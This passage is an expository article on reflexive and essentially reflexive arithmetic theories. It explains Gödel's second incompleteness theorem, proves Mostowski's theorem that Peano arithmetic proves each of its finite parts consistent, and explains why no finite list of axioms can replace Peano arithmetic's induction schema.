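# Reflexive and essentially reflexive theories: how a formal system can prove each of its finite parts consistent, and what that says about self-trust

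## Peano arithmetic and the sentence that says it is consistent (to 1951)

A formal theory consists of a set of axioms in a fixed formal language and everything that follows from them by logic. The theory is consistent if no contradiction follows. It is reflexive if it proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, and essentially reflexive if every consistent theory that extends it in the same language is also reflexive. The best-known example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of addition and multiplication on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA proves that each of its finite parts is consistent, but Kurt Gödel published a theorem in 1931 that implies PA cannot prove the consistency of the whole unless it is inconsistent. Logicians have used this difference to show, among other things, that no finite list of axioms can replace PA's infinite one. Philosophers have argued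 over whether it bears on a reasoner's confidence in its own reasoning.

### The axioms

The language of PA has a name for zero, 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", and the signs + and ×. The number 3, for instance, is SSS0. Cheng (2020), in *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, lists six axioms for these symbols, which hold for all numbers x and y:

- Sx ≠ 0
- if Sx = Sy, then x = y
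- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x

These suffice to work out any particular sum or product, but they are nearly useless for proving general laws. Cheng notes that Robinson arithmetic, which adds to these six axioms the axiom that every number except 0 comes directly after some number, cannot even prove that addition is associative. Proving general laws requires induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and Sx has it whenever x has it, then every number has it.

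PA is a first-order theory, which means that its variables range over numbers and never over properties of numbers. No single axiom of the form "for every property ..." is therefore available. PA has an axiom schema instead, a rule that yields one axiom for each formula φ(x) of the language:

[φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx))] → ∀x φ(x)

Here ∧ means "and", → means "if ... then", and ∀x means "for every x"; ∃x will mean "there is an x" and ¬ will mean "not". Take 0 + x = x as the formula φ(x). The schema then yields this axiom:

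[0 + 0 = 0 ∧ ∀x(0 + x = x → 0 + Sx = Sx)] → ∀x(0 + x = x)

Both conditions in the square brackets follow from the axioms for addition. The equation 0 + 0 = 0 is a case of x + 0 = x. And 0 + Sx equals S(0 + x), which equals Sx if 0 + x = x. So PA proves that 0 + x = x for every x. Each formula gives its own induction axiom, and there are infinitely many formulas, so PA has infinitely many axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that a mechanical check can still tell whether a given sentence has the form that the schema prescribes.

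### Σn and Πn formulas

Logicians classify the formulas of arithmetic by their quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". They do not count bounded quantifiers, such as "for every x up to y", because a finite search can check them. A Σ1 formula has a block of unbounded "there is" quantifiers in front of a part whose quantifiers are all bounded. "There is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes" is a Σ1 sentence. A Π1 formula has a block of "for every" quantifiers in front instead, as in Goldbach's conjecture, "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Formulas in the higher classes have more blocks, alternating between the two kinds of quantifier. "There is a number x such that, for every y above x, y and y + 2 are not both prime" is Σ2, and its negation, the twin prime conjecture, is Π2.

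PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. Some number witnesses the sentence, a finite calculation confirms the witness, and PA can reproduce that calculation step by step. PA may not prove a true Π1 sentence, because no finite amount of checking covers every number.

The same classes divide PA into layers. IΣn keeps the basic axioms but allows induction only for Σn formulas. Cheng describes PA as the union of all the IΣn, which grow strictly stronger as n increases. Any finite set of PA's axioms fits inside one of these layers, because its finitely many induction formulas have a maximum complexity.

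### Proofs as numbers

A proof in PA is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. Gödel translated such sequences into numbers, so that a theory of numbers could also serve as a theory of proofs. The translation starts by giving each symbol a number. If 0 has the number 1 and = has the number 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these numbers as exponents of successive primes gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. The same method, applied to a sequence of formula codes, gives a single number for a whole proof. Other codings work just as well, provided that formulas and proofs can be converted mechanically into numbers and back.

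Now let T be PA or any other theory whose axioms one can recognise mechanically. Whether the number x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y is then a question that a calculation settles, and there is an arithmetical formula Prf_T(x, y) that expresses it. If the answer is yes for two particular numbers, PA proves the corresponding instance of the formula, and if the answer is no, PA proves its negation. Two further definitions build on this one:

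- Pr_T(φ) is the formula "there is an x such that x codes a proof of φ from the axioms of T". It is Σ1.
- Con(T) is the sentence ¬Pr_T(0=1), or equivalently "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0=1 from the axioms of T". It is Π1.

Con(PA) is thus a statement about numbers, written in the same formal language as 0 + x = x, though far longer. It is true if and only if PA is consistent.

A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms. A proof of 0=1 in PA would therefore be a proof of 0=1 from some finite part of PA. If PA|n denotes the first n axioms of PA in a fixed listing, then PA is consistent exactly when every PA|n is consistent. This argument is elementary enough to be carried out in PA, so PA proves that Con(PA) is equivalent to "for every n, Con(PA|n)".

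### Hilbert's aim and Gödel's second theorem

David Hilbert called for a consistency proof in 1900, when he put the consistency of the theory of real numbers second on his list of open problems. By the 1920s he had turned this demand into a programme. Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, stresses that Hilbert wanted to justify the use of the infinite in mathematics, not to banish it. His plan was to write mathematics out as a formal theory and then show that no derivation in that theory ends in a contradiction. The second step was to use only "finitary" reasoning, which deals with concrete finite objects such as strings of symbols and never appeals to a completed infinity. In 1928 Hilbert believed that his collaborators Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had already found such a proof for number theory.

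In September 1930 Gödel announced the first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg. In his 1931 paper he proved that even elementary arithmetic contains propositions that the formal system can neither prove nor disprove. Von Neumann, who was in the audience at the conference, soon wrote to him with a corollary about consistency. Gödel had already found it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*. This corollary is the second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, has mechanically recognisable axioms and contains enough arithmetic, then T does not prove Con(T).

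"Enough arithmetic" means enough to establish three facts about provability, the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves Pr_T(φ).
- D2: T proves Pr_T(φ → ψ) → (Pr_T(φ) → Pr_T(ψ)).
- D3: T proves Pr_T(φ) → Pr_T(Pr_T(φ)).

For PA, D1 holds because an actual proof of φ has a code, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ. D3 is harder, since it requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimate that this takes about a dozen pages of tedious work. Gödel only sketched a proof of his second theorem and never published the promised details. Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first full proof in 1939, and Martin Löb put the conditions in their present form in 1955.

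The proof also needs a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ ¬Pr_T(G).

Gödel's diagonal construction supplies such a sentence, G. The proof below uses only the equivalence, and doesn't depend on the common reading of G as a statement of its own unprovability.

1. From the equivalence, T proves G → (Pr_T(G) → 0=1), because G and Pr_T(G) together are contradictory.
2. By D1, T proves that the sentence in step 1 is provable. Two uses of D2 then give Pr_T(G) → (Pr_T(Pr_T(G)) → Pr_T(0=1)).
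3. By D3, T proves Pr_T(G) → Pr_T(Pr_T(G)). Together with step 2 this gives Pr_T(G) → Pr_T(0=1).
4. Turned round, step 3 reads Con(T) → ¬Pr_T(G), and so, by the equivalence, T proves Con(T) → G.

Suppose T proves Con(T). Then T proves G by step 4, and so proves Pr_T(G) by D1. But G is equivalent in T to ¬Pr_T(G), so T also proves ¬Pr_T(G) and is therefore inconsistent.

The formula "x codes a sentence" satisfies all three conditions (an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*), so the conditions do not define provability. For that formula, the theorem shows only that a consistent T cannot prove that 0=1 is not a sentence, which no one would expect it to prove.

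A proof of PA's consistency in PA itself would have been worth little. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency, so a proof of Con(T) in T gives a doubter no reason to trust T. The theorem damages Hilbert's programme because Hilbert had hoped to prove strong theories consistent by means of weak ones, and if T does not prove Con(T), then no theory weaker than T proves it either. Bernays saw this consequence when he studied Gödel's paper in January 1931, and he also saw that it depends on the assumption that the formal theory can reproduce finitary reasoning.

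### Nonstandard numbers

If PA is consistent and does not prove Con(PA), then adding ¬Con(PA) to it as a new axiom gives a consistent theory. Yet this theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that it is inconsistent itself. By Gödel's earlier completeness theorem, every consistent first-order theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true. So there is a structure in which every axiom of PA is true and Con(PA) is false.

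In such a model some element c satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0=1 from the axioms of PA". The element c cannot be 0, because PA proves that 0 does not code such a proof, and whatever PA proves is true in the model. For the same reason, c cannot be any other ordinary number. PA also proves, for each ordinary number n, that the only numbers up to n are 0, 1, ..., n, so c must be larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such an element a nonstandard number. Any proof that could be written out, however long, has an ordinary number as its code, so c does not code an actual proof of a contradiction, even though it satisfies the formula.

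If PA is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true of the natural numbers, it does not prove ¬Con(PA) either. Con(PA) is then a true Π1 sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

### Gentzen's proof and the remaining question

A proof of Con(PA) must use something that PA lacks, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen identified a sufficient addition. Ordinary induction works because no sequence of natural numbers can decrease forever, and Gentzen's proof extends this principle to a longer ordering. Zach illustrates the extension with pairs of numbers, ordered by their first members and, where those are equal, by their second. From (1, 0) one may step down to (0, 1000) or (0, 1000000), but after that the second member must shrink, so the descent still ends. Gentzen used a much longer ordering, whose length logicians call ε0. He gave each proof in PA a position in this ordering and described a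 procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another at a lower position. Repeating the procedure would produce an endless descent, which the extended principle rules out, so PA cannot prove a contradiction.

The proof thus assumes that the ordering of length ε0 permits no endless descent. PA cannot prove this assumption, or it would prove Con(PA). The rest of Gentzen's reasoning is elementary, and his theory does not contain PA, since it lacks induction for arbitrary formulas. How much security the proof gives depends on whether one finds the assumption about ε0 more evident than the axioms of PA.

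In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that someone who perceives with certainty that a set of axioms is correct also perceives that it is consistent, and so "has a mathematical insight not derivable from his axioms". Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom captures that insight for PA, but by the second incompleteness theorem the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either.

Still, the theorem rules out a proof in PA only of the general statement that no number codes a PA proof of 0=1. For each ordinary number, PA does prove that this number codes no such proof, which amounts to checking a single candidate. The sentences Con(PA|1), Con(PA|2), Con(PA|3) and so on fall between these extremes. Con(PA|n) excludes every candidate that uses only the first n axioms, which is infinitely many candidates but not all of them. Gödel's 1931 argument does not settle how many of these sentences PA can prove.

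## Peano arithmetic proves each of its finite parts consistent (1952)

The Polish logician Andrzej Mostowski showed in 1952 that PA proves Con(PA|n) for every ordinary number n. Artemov calls this result Mostowski's reflexivity theorem in *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025).

### Reflexive and essentially reflexive

A theory T is reflexive if it proves Con(F) for every finite set F of its axioms, and essentially reflexive if every consistent extension of T in the same language is reflexive.

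The definition of "reflexive" requires a proof for each finite part, and these proofs need not have anything in common. Whether F consists of axioms or theorems makes no difference, since finitely many theorems follow from finitely many axioms. The word "consistent" in the second definition only excludes a trivial case, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including Con(F) for each of its finite parts F.

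Neither definition requires the axioms of T to be mechanically recognisable, although Gödel's second theorem does. A finite set can always be written out as a list, so the sentence Con(F) exists for every finite F. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic therefore counts as a theory here, even though no mechanical procedure can list it. It is reflexive because each of its finite parts is consistent, so each sentence Con(F) is true and belongs to the set.

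### Step 1: one sentence in place of a finite list

The natural argument for the consistency of axioms one believes is that the axioms are true, logical inference preserves truth, and 0=1 is false, so 0=1 cannot be derived from them. The standard proof of Mostowski's theorem carries out this argument inside PA for one finite part at a time.

Let F consist of the axioms A₁, ..., A_k, and let A be the single sentence A₁ ∧ ... ∧ A_k. PA can verify that the same sentences follow from A as from F, because a derivation from either can be mechanically turned into a derivation from the other. We may also assume that F includes the axiom Sx ≠ 0, since we can add it if it is missing, and the consistency of the larger set implies the consistency of the smaller one. Then 0=1 contradicts A, so a derivation of 0=1 from A amounts to a derivation of ¬A from logic alone. We still have to show in PA that no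 such derivation of ¬A exists.

Write Con(A) for the sentence that no number codes a proof of 0=1 from A. The proof establishes the following for every sentence A in the language of arithmetic:

PA proves A → Con(A).

If A joins finitely many axioms of PA, then PA proves A as well, and Con(A) follows.

### Step 2: truth for sentences of limited complexity

The argument uses the notion of truth, so formalizing it in PA requires a formula that expresses truth. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no formula can express truth for all sentences of arithmetic. Suppose there were a formula True(x) such that PA proved True(φ) ↔ φ for every sentence φ. Gödel's diagonal construction, which produced the sentence G, would also produce a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ ¬True(L). PA would then prove True(L) ↔ ¬True(L), which is a contradiction.

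This problem does not arise for truth restricted to sentences of limited complexity. Let the complexity of a sentence be the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. The equation 0 + 0 = 0 has complexity 0. The sentence ∃x(x × SS0 = SSSSSS0), "some number doubled is six", has complexity 1, and ∀x∃y(x = y + y ∨ x = S(y + y)), "every number is even or comes directly after an even number", has complexity 2 (∨ means "or"). Artemov sorts formulas into the classes Σn instead, but counting nested quantifiers makes the construction shorter to explain without changing its idea.

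A partial truth definition Tr_n is a formula that defines truth for sentences of complexity up to n. The construction starts with sentences that have no quantifiers, which combine equations between particular numbers using words like "and" and "not". We can determine whether such a sentence is true by calculating both sides of each equation, comparing them, and applying the truth tables. Tr_0 is the formula that expresses in PA "there is a record of this calculation that ends in 'true'".

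Each further level uses the one below it. For a formula φ(x) of complexity at most n, writing φ(k) for the sentence with the numeral for k in place of x, the definition is:

- Tr_{n+1}(∃xφ(x)) holds if and only if Tr_n(φ(k)) holds for some number k.
- Tr_{n+1}(∀xφ(x)) holds if and only if Tr_n(φ(k)) holds for every number k.

Truth tables then determine the truth of sentences built from these with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". Tr_1 holds of the sentence about doubling if Tr_0 holds of k × SS0 = SSSSSS0 for some number k, as it does for k = 3.

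The formula Tr_{n+1} contains Tr_n and adds further quantifiers, so these formulas grow without end. Each ordinary number n has its own formula, but no single formula Tr(n, x), with n as a variable, can replace them all. Such a formula would define truth for all sentences at once, which Tarski's argument rules out. The diagonal sentence for Tr_n does not lead to a contradiction, because it contains Tr_n and its complexity is therefore greater than n.

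PA proves facts of two kinds about Tr_n. The first are general laws, such as "for all sentences φ and ψ of complexity at most n, φ ∧ ψ is true if and only if both φ and ψ are". *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) gives laws of this kind for the connectives, the quantifiers and modus ponens, the rule that leads from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. The other facts are Tarski's biconditionals. For each sentence φ of complexity at most n, PA proves

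Tr_n(φ) ↔ φ.

To prove the biconditional for φ, one works through φ from the outside inwards, applying the matching clause of the definition at each symbol. PA proves ¬Tr_n(0=1) using the biconditional for 0=1. If n is the complexity of the sentence A from step 1, PA also proves A → Tr_n(A) using the biconditional for A.

A sufficiently strong theory with finitely many axioms can prove in the same way that its own axioms are true. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) makes this observation for theories of numbers and sets of numbers. The proof joins the axioms into one sentence and uses a partial truth definition that covers it. By Gödel's theorem, such a theory still cannot prove itself consistent unless it is inconsistent. The difficulty of a consistency proof therefore lies in following truth from the axioms through every possible derivation, which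 takes two more steps.

### Step 3: derivations that pass through complex sentences

A derivation from A may contain sentences far more complex than A, because modus ponens can derive ψ from any φ and φ → ψ, and φ need not appear in ψ. For instance, a derivation could prove φ ∨ ¬φ for some φ with fifty nested quantifiers, then derive 0=1 in each case. If A has complexity 2, Tr_2 does not apply to the lines containing φ. Choosing Tr_50 instead does not solve the problem, because another derivation will contain a sentence of complexity 51.

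Some published sketches of the proof choose a separate truth definition for each derivation. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, takes an arbitrary derivation d and selects a truth definition complex enough for all the formulas in d. This works for any derivation that someone could write out, because the derivation has a most complex formula and PA can prove, with the corresponding Tr_m, that the derivation does not end in 0=1.

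But Con(A) is a single sentence about all derivations, so a proof of it in PA has to treat d as a variable. If m depends on d, then m is a variable too, and the proof would need the formula Tr(m, x), which does not exist. The method therefore gives a separate proof for each derivation but does not prove Con(A). Grobner's conclusion that PA and its extensions are reflexive is correct, but proving it requires a complexity bound that depends only on A.

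A theorem that Gentzen published in 1935, the year before his consistency proof, supplies the bound. Gentzen wrote derivations as sequences of lines of the form

C₁, ..., C_i ⇒ D₁, ..., D_j,

which mean "if all the formulas on the left hold, then at least one on the right holds". A line with nothing on the right means that the formulas on the left contradict one another, so a derivation of "A ⇒" is a refutation of A. In this system only one rule, called cut, makes a formula disappear. Writing Γ and Δ for lists of formulas, cut leads from

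Γ ⇒ Δ, C and C, Γ ⇒ Δ

to Γ ⇒ Δ. The formula C works like a lemma, which one proves, uses and then leaves out of the result.

Gentzen's cut elimination theorem states that a mechanical procedure can turn any purely logical derivation into one with the same last line and no cuts. In a derivation without cuts, every formula is a part of some formula in the last line, possibly with other terms in place of its variables. If the last line is "A ⇒", no formula in the derivation is more complex than A, and the same Tr_n covers them all. (The laws for the equality sign may force the procedure to leave some cuts on equations. Equations have no quantifiers, so every Tr_n covers them.)

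Removing cuts can make a derivation enormously longer. Its length can grow like a tower of powers of 2, as in the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536, where each number is 2 raised to the power of the one before it. The next number in the sequence has 19,729 digits. To verify cut elimination, a theory needs to prove that such towers always have a value. PA does this by induction, since if a tower has a value v, the tower one step higher has the value 2^v. Buss (1998), in *First-Order Proof Theory of Arithmetic*, separates strong theories of arithmetic from weak ones by whether they prove the arithmetical version of cut elimination, which in practice means proving that every tower has a value.

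Joosten's (2018) paper on weak theories, *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic*, defines reflexivity in a way that avoids this step. It calls a theory reflexive if, for each n, the theory proves that no contradiction can be derived using only axioms with codes up to n and formulas of complexity up to n. A fixed truth definition handles such derivations directly. Joosten notes that this definition of reflexivity agrees with the usual one for strong theories, but that the difference is essential for weak ones.

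### Step 4: induction along the derivation

Now argue in PA. Suppose there is a derivation of "A ⇒" from logic alone. By cut elimination there is also one in which every formula has complexity at most n, where n is the complexity of A. The claim is that every line of this derivation has the following property:

for all values of its free variables, if every formula on the left is true according to Tr_n, then some formula on the right is true according to Tr_n.

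Because n is fixed, this property is a single formula of arithmetic, and PA has an induction axiom for it. The induction is on the lines of the derivation. Starting lines such as φ ⇒ φ have the property, and each rule preserves it. For example, one rule leads from Γ ⇒ Δ, φ(t) to Γ ⇒ Δ, ∃xφ(x). Suppose everything in Γ is true. Because the earlier line has the property, either something in Δ is true, in which case the new line has the property too, or φ(t) is true. If φ(t) is true, then φ(k) is true, where k is the value of t, so ∃xφ(x) is true by the general law for ∃. The other rules are no harder to check.

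The last line, "A ⇒", also has the property. Since it has no formula on the right, A is not true according to Tr_n, and the biconditional for A then gives ¬A. So PA proves that if A is logically refutable, then ¬A. The contrapositive is A → Con(A), which completes the proof.

The formula used in this induction contains Tr_n, so it becomes more complex as A does. PA has induction for every formula, so it can carry out the argument however complex A is. A finitely axiomatised theory like IΣ1 can prove its own axioms true, as in step 2, but it lacks the induction axiom needed to prove that every derivation from them preserves truth.

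### Robinson arithmetic and the layers of PA

Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a convenient example because it has only one axiom beyond the six basic axioms of PA. This seventh axiom says that every number except 0 is the successor of some number. PA proves it by induction on the formula x = 0 ∨ ∃y(x = Sy), which holds for 0 by its first half and for Sx by its second, taking y to be x. So PA proves the conjunction A of the seven axioms.

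None of Q's seven axioms has more than two nested quantifiers, so A has complexity 2 and Tr_2 suffices. Any refutation of A can be converted into one that, apart from equations, contains only parts of the axioms, such as ∃y(t = Sy) or ∀y(St = Sy → t = y) for some term t. By step 4, if such a refutation existed, Tr_2(A) would be false. But PA proves A, and therefore Tr_2(A). Hence PA proves Con(Q).

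Few people doubt that Q is consistent, but proving it takes a theory of some strength. Buss presents a theorem of Jeff Paris and Alex Wilkie that Q cannot prove Con(Q) even when extended with induction for formulas with only bounded quantifiers and an axiom that powers always have a value. The extended theory still cannot prove that the towers of powers in cut elimination always have a value.

The same method works for the layers of PA and shows that IΣ(n+1) proves Con(IΣn) for each n ≥ 1. We treat induction for Σn formulas as a rule of derivation instead of an axiom, so that cut elimination leaves only Σn formulas and their parts in a derivation of a contradiction. Step 4 needs induction for a statement of the form "for all values of the variables, if everything on the left is true, something on the right is true", which is a Π(n+1) statement when truth is truth for Σn formulas. As Buss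 records, induction for Π(n+1) formulas is equivalent to induction for Σ(n+1) formulas, so IΣ(n+1) has exactly the induction required.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, IΣn does not prove Con(IΣn) if IΣn is consistent. But the next theory, IΣn+1, does prove it. So IΣ2 is strictly stronger than IΣ1, IΣ3 is strictly stronger than IΣ2, and so on. PA contains all of these theories and therefore proves each of them consistent. Because the sequence keeps getting stronger, no finite list of axioms can replace PA's.

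### Why every extension is reflexive too

PA proves A → Con(A) for every sentence A in the language of arithmetic. Let T be any theory in that language that contains PA, and let A be the conjunction of finitely many axioms of T. T proves A, and it proves A → Con(A) because PA does, so T proves Con(A). This holds whether or not the axioms that T adds to PA are true. Every such T therefore proves each of its finite parts consistent, which makes PA essentially reflexive.

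It does matter that T has the same language as PA. If a theory adds to PA a new symbol P and some axioms about it, the proof fails at steps 2 and 4, because no Tr_n covers sentences containing P and PA's schema gives no induction for formulas containing P. If the new theory also has induction for all formulas with P, one can build new truth definitions that cover P, and the proof works again. Grobner sketches a similar argument for ZF, the standard theory of sets, and for its extensions in the language of set theory.

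Not every reflexive theory is essentially reflexive. Joosten mentions primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) as an example of a reflexive theory. PRA has a symbol for each function computable by a certain simple kind of recursion, and it has induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Adding induction for Σ1 formulas in the same language gives a theory that proves exactly the same sentences about 0, S, + and × as IΣ1. Since IΣ1 is equivalent to a finite list of axioms, the enlarged theory would prove Con(IΣ1) if it were reflexive, and then IΣ1 would prove Con(IΣ1) too. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so PRA has an extension in its own language that is not reflexive. PA has no such extension, because it already has all the induction that the proof of reflexivity requires, whatever axioms are added.

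### "Each" and "all"

In an online discussion of the theorem, one commenter objected that PA would then have to prove itself consistent. The commenter argued that if PA were inconsistent, it would prove some sentence and its negation. The two proofs together would use only finitely many axioms, so some finite part of PA would be inconsistent. Since PA proves that its finite parts are consistent, the commenter reasoned, it should be able to rule this out.

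Most of this argument is correct: it is the one by which PA proves that Con(PA) is equivalent to "for every n, Con(PA|n)". The mistake lies in the phrase "PA proves that its finite parts are consistent", which can mean any of three things:

- For each n, PA proves Con(PA|n).
- PA proves the sentence "for all n, PA proves Con(PA|n)".
- PA proves the sentence "for all n, Con(PA|n)".

The first is Mostowski's theorem, which gives infinitely many proofs in PA, one for each n. The commenter's argument depends on the last of the three, a single proof in PA of one general sentence. That sentence is equivalent in PA to Con(PA), so PA proves it only if PA is inconsistent.

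A direct argument also shows why the separate proofs do not combine into one. Suppose PA proved "for all n, Con(PA|n)". The proof would use only finitely many axioms, all among the first k for some k, which we can take to be large enough for PA|k to satisfy the conditions of Gödel's theorem. Then PA|k would prove the general sentence, and hence its instance Con(PA|k). By Gödel's theorem PA|k would be inconsistent, and so would PA. The same reasoning shows that PA's proof of Con(PA|k) must use some axiom beyond the first k. As n grows, the proofs of Con(PA|n) keep requiring new induction axioms, and no finite proof can contain them all.

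The same gap occurs in simpler theories. Q proves 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and every further equation of this form by a short calculation, but it does not prove that 0 + x = x for every x. Q could prove this if it had the induction axiom for this formula. Adding an induction axiom would not help PA in the same way, because PA already has them all.

The middle claim on the list is true. PA proves Mostowski's theorem, in the form "for all n, PA proves Con(PA|n)". A computer could follow steps 1 to 4. Given n, it would write out the first n axioms, join them into a sentence A, determine A's complexity m, write out Tr_m and assemble the proof of Con(A). PA can verify that this procedure produces a correct proof for every n. Artemov gives the formalised theorem and points out that it does not count as a proof of PA's consistency. Getting from "PA proves Con(PA|n)" to "Con(PA|n)" requires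 assuming that what PA proves is true, which PA cannot prove in general.

The fact that PA proves Con(PA|n) for every n does not by itself show that PA is consistent, because it would also hold if PA were inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, including Con(PA|n) for every n, and some of these sentences would be false.

### A reflexive theory that proves its own inconsistency

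Let U be PA with ¬Con(PA) as an additional axiom. U is consistent if PA is, even though it proves its own inconsistency. It also extends PA in the same language, so it is reflexive.

Take the finite part of U that consists of the first n axioms of PA and the axiom ¬Con(PA). Let A be the sentence that joins them. PA proves A → Con(A), and U proves A, so U proves Con(A). In other words, U proves that no contradiction follows from the first n axioms of PA together with the statement that PA is inconsistent. It proves this for every n. Among the theorems of U are therefore:

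- Con(PA|1), Con(PA|2), Con(PA|3) and so on without end
- "there is an n for which PA|n is inconsistent", which is equivalent to ¬Con(PA)

The second item is the statement that an exception exists, and the sentences in the first item rule out each ordinary number. No contradiction follows, because a proof in U can use only finitely many of those sentences. Logicians call U ω-inconsistent because it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, for each ordinary number, that this number does not have it.

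In a model of U the exception is a nonstandard number, and so is the element c that satisfies "x codes a proof of 0=1 from the axioms of PA". PA proves Con(IΣn) for each ordinary n, so in the model no contradiction follows from any of these layers of PA. The proof coded by c must therefore use induction for a "formula" whose number of alternating quantifier blocks is nonstandard. Nobody could write down such a formula, and no ordinary layer of PA has an induction axiom for it.

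If PA is consistent, ¬Con(PA) is false of the natural numbers, so U is not sound. But U is reflexive for the same reason that PA is, so reflexivity is not evidence that a theory is sound. It isn't evidence of consistency either. An inconsistent extension of PA would have an inconsistent finite part F and would still prove Con(F). The proof could follow the four steps above without any error in logic. Those steps derive Con(A) from A, so someone who doubts the axioms in A has the same reason to doubt the conclusion.

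## Why no finite list of axioms is enough (1952–1961)

No finite list of axioms is enough for PA, because its layers IΣ1, IΣ2 and so on keep getting stronger. Essential reflexivity gives the stronger result that no consistent theory extending PA in the same language can be finitely axiomatised.

### The proof from Gödel's theorem

Suppose T is a consistent theory that extends PA in the same language, and that all of T's theorems follow from a finite list F of axioms.

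1. F is a finite part of T, and PA is essentially reflexive, so T proves Con(F).
2. F has the same theorems as T, so F proves Con(F) too.
3. A finite list is mechanically recognisable, and F proves everything that PA proves, so Gödel's second theorem applies to F. Since F is consistent, it does not prove Con(F), which contradicts step 2.

The sentences in F can have any form, so no single consistent sentence of arithmetic implies every induction axiom, even if it is false or implies more than PA proves. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic therefore has no finite axiomatisation, and neither does PA + ¬Con(PA) if PA is consistent.

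Volume 39 of *Fundamenta Mathematicae* (1952) contains two proofs that PA is not finitely axiomatisable, one in Mostowski's paper on reflexivity and the other by the Polish mathematician Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski. Charles Parsons learned Mostowski's argument from a 1955 paper by Georg Kreisel and Hao Wang, and admitted in a mailing-list post, *re. mathematical induction* (Parsons 1999), that he had only just discovered it in Mostowski. He was replying to William Tait, who had pointed out that Gentzen's work in the 1930s already contained the materials for a proof. By cut elimination, a proof that uses induction only for formulas below some complexity need not contain any formula above it. Showing that such proofs never reach a contradiction requires only part of Gentzen's ordering ε0, and PA can prove that each such part contains no endless descent. Parsons agreed, but knew of nobody who had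 worked this out before Ryll-Nardzewski's proof became known.

### Ryll-Nardzewski's route through nonstandard models

Ryll-Nardzewski (1952), in *The role of the axiom of induction in elementary arithmetic*, used a nonstandard model that Thoralf Skolem had constructed. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) gives a short proof that such models exist, using the compactness theorem, by which a theory has a model if each of its finite parts has one. We add to T a new name c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. Any finite number of these axioms hold in a model of T if c names a large enough ordinary number. So some model of T satisfies them all, and in that model c names a nonstandard number.

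The modern version of the model-theoretic argument starts from the fact that every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to a Σn sentence for some n. Because T has finitely many axioms, one n ≥ 1 is large enough for all of them, so we may suppose that every axiom of T is Σn.

1. Let M be a model of T with a nonstandard element c. Let K consist of the elements of M that some Σn formula singles out with the help of c. That is, a belongs to K if some Σn formula φ(x, y) is true in M when x is a and y is c, and for no other value of x. K contains c and all the ordinary numbers, and it is closed under addition and multiplication.
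2. Every Σn sentence that is true in M is also true in K. A Σn sentence asserts that there are numbers satisfying some simpler formula. M satisfies induction, so if it contains a number of the required kind, it contains a least one. "The least number such that ..." singles that number out, so it belongs to K. All the axioms of T are therefore true in K.
3. Let D(b) be the formula "a Σn formula with a code below b singles out each number, with the help of c". A partial truth definition makes it possible to write D(b) in the language of arithmetic. Every element of K has a formula that singles it out, and the code of that formula is an ordinary number. So D(b) is true in K for every nonstandard b. For an ordinary b it is false, because b formulas single out at most b elements and K is infinite.
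4. In K, then, ¬D(0) is true, and ¬D(b) always implies ¬D(b + 1), but ¬D(c) is false. Induction fails for ¬D(b), so K is not a model of PA.

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, because T contains PA. The argument does not refer to proofs or consistency sentences. It requires only that all the axioms are Σn, not that there are finitely many of them.

### Axioms of bounded complexity

Michael Rabin published the stronger theorem in *Non-standard models and independence of the induction axiom* (1961). It states that for each n, no set of Σn sentences axiomatises a consistent extension of PA in the same language, even if the set is infinite and no algorithm can recognise its members. Enayat and Visser (2023), in *Incompleteness of boundedly axiomatizable theories*, note Rabin's remark that several others, including Solomon Feferman and Dana Scott, may have known the result without publishing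 it.

The theorem applies even to the set of all true sentences of arithmetic with at most a million nested quantifiers. These sentences settle Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture and the consistency of PA, and no computer program could list them. Yet some induction axiom of PA does not follow from them. If all of PA did, they would axiomatise a consistent extension of PA with bounded complexity, which the theorem rules out.

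Rabin's proof used nonstandard models. Enayat and Visser mention a second proof, which extends Mostowski's and uses partial truth definitions and Gödel's second theorem. As before, the complexity of a sentence is its number of nested quantifiers. Con(Tr_n) stands for the sentence "no contradiction follows from sentences that are true according to Tr_n".

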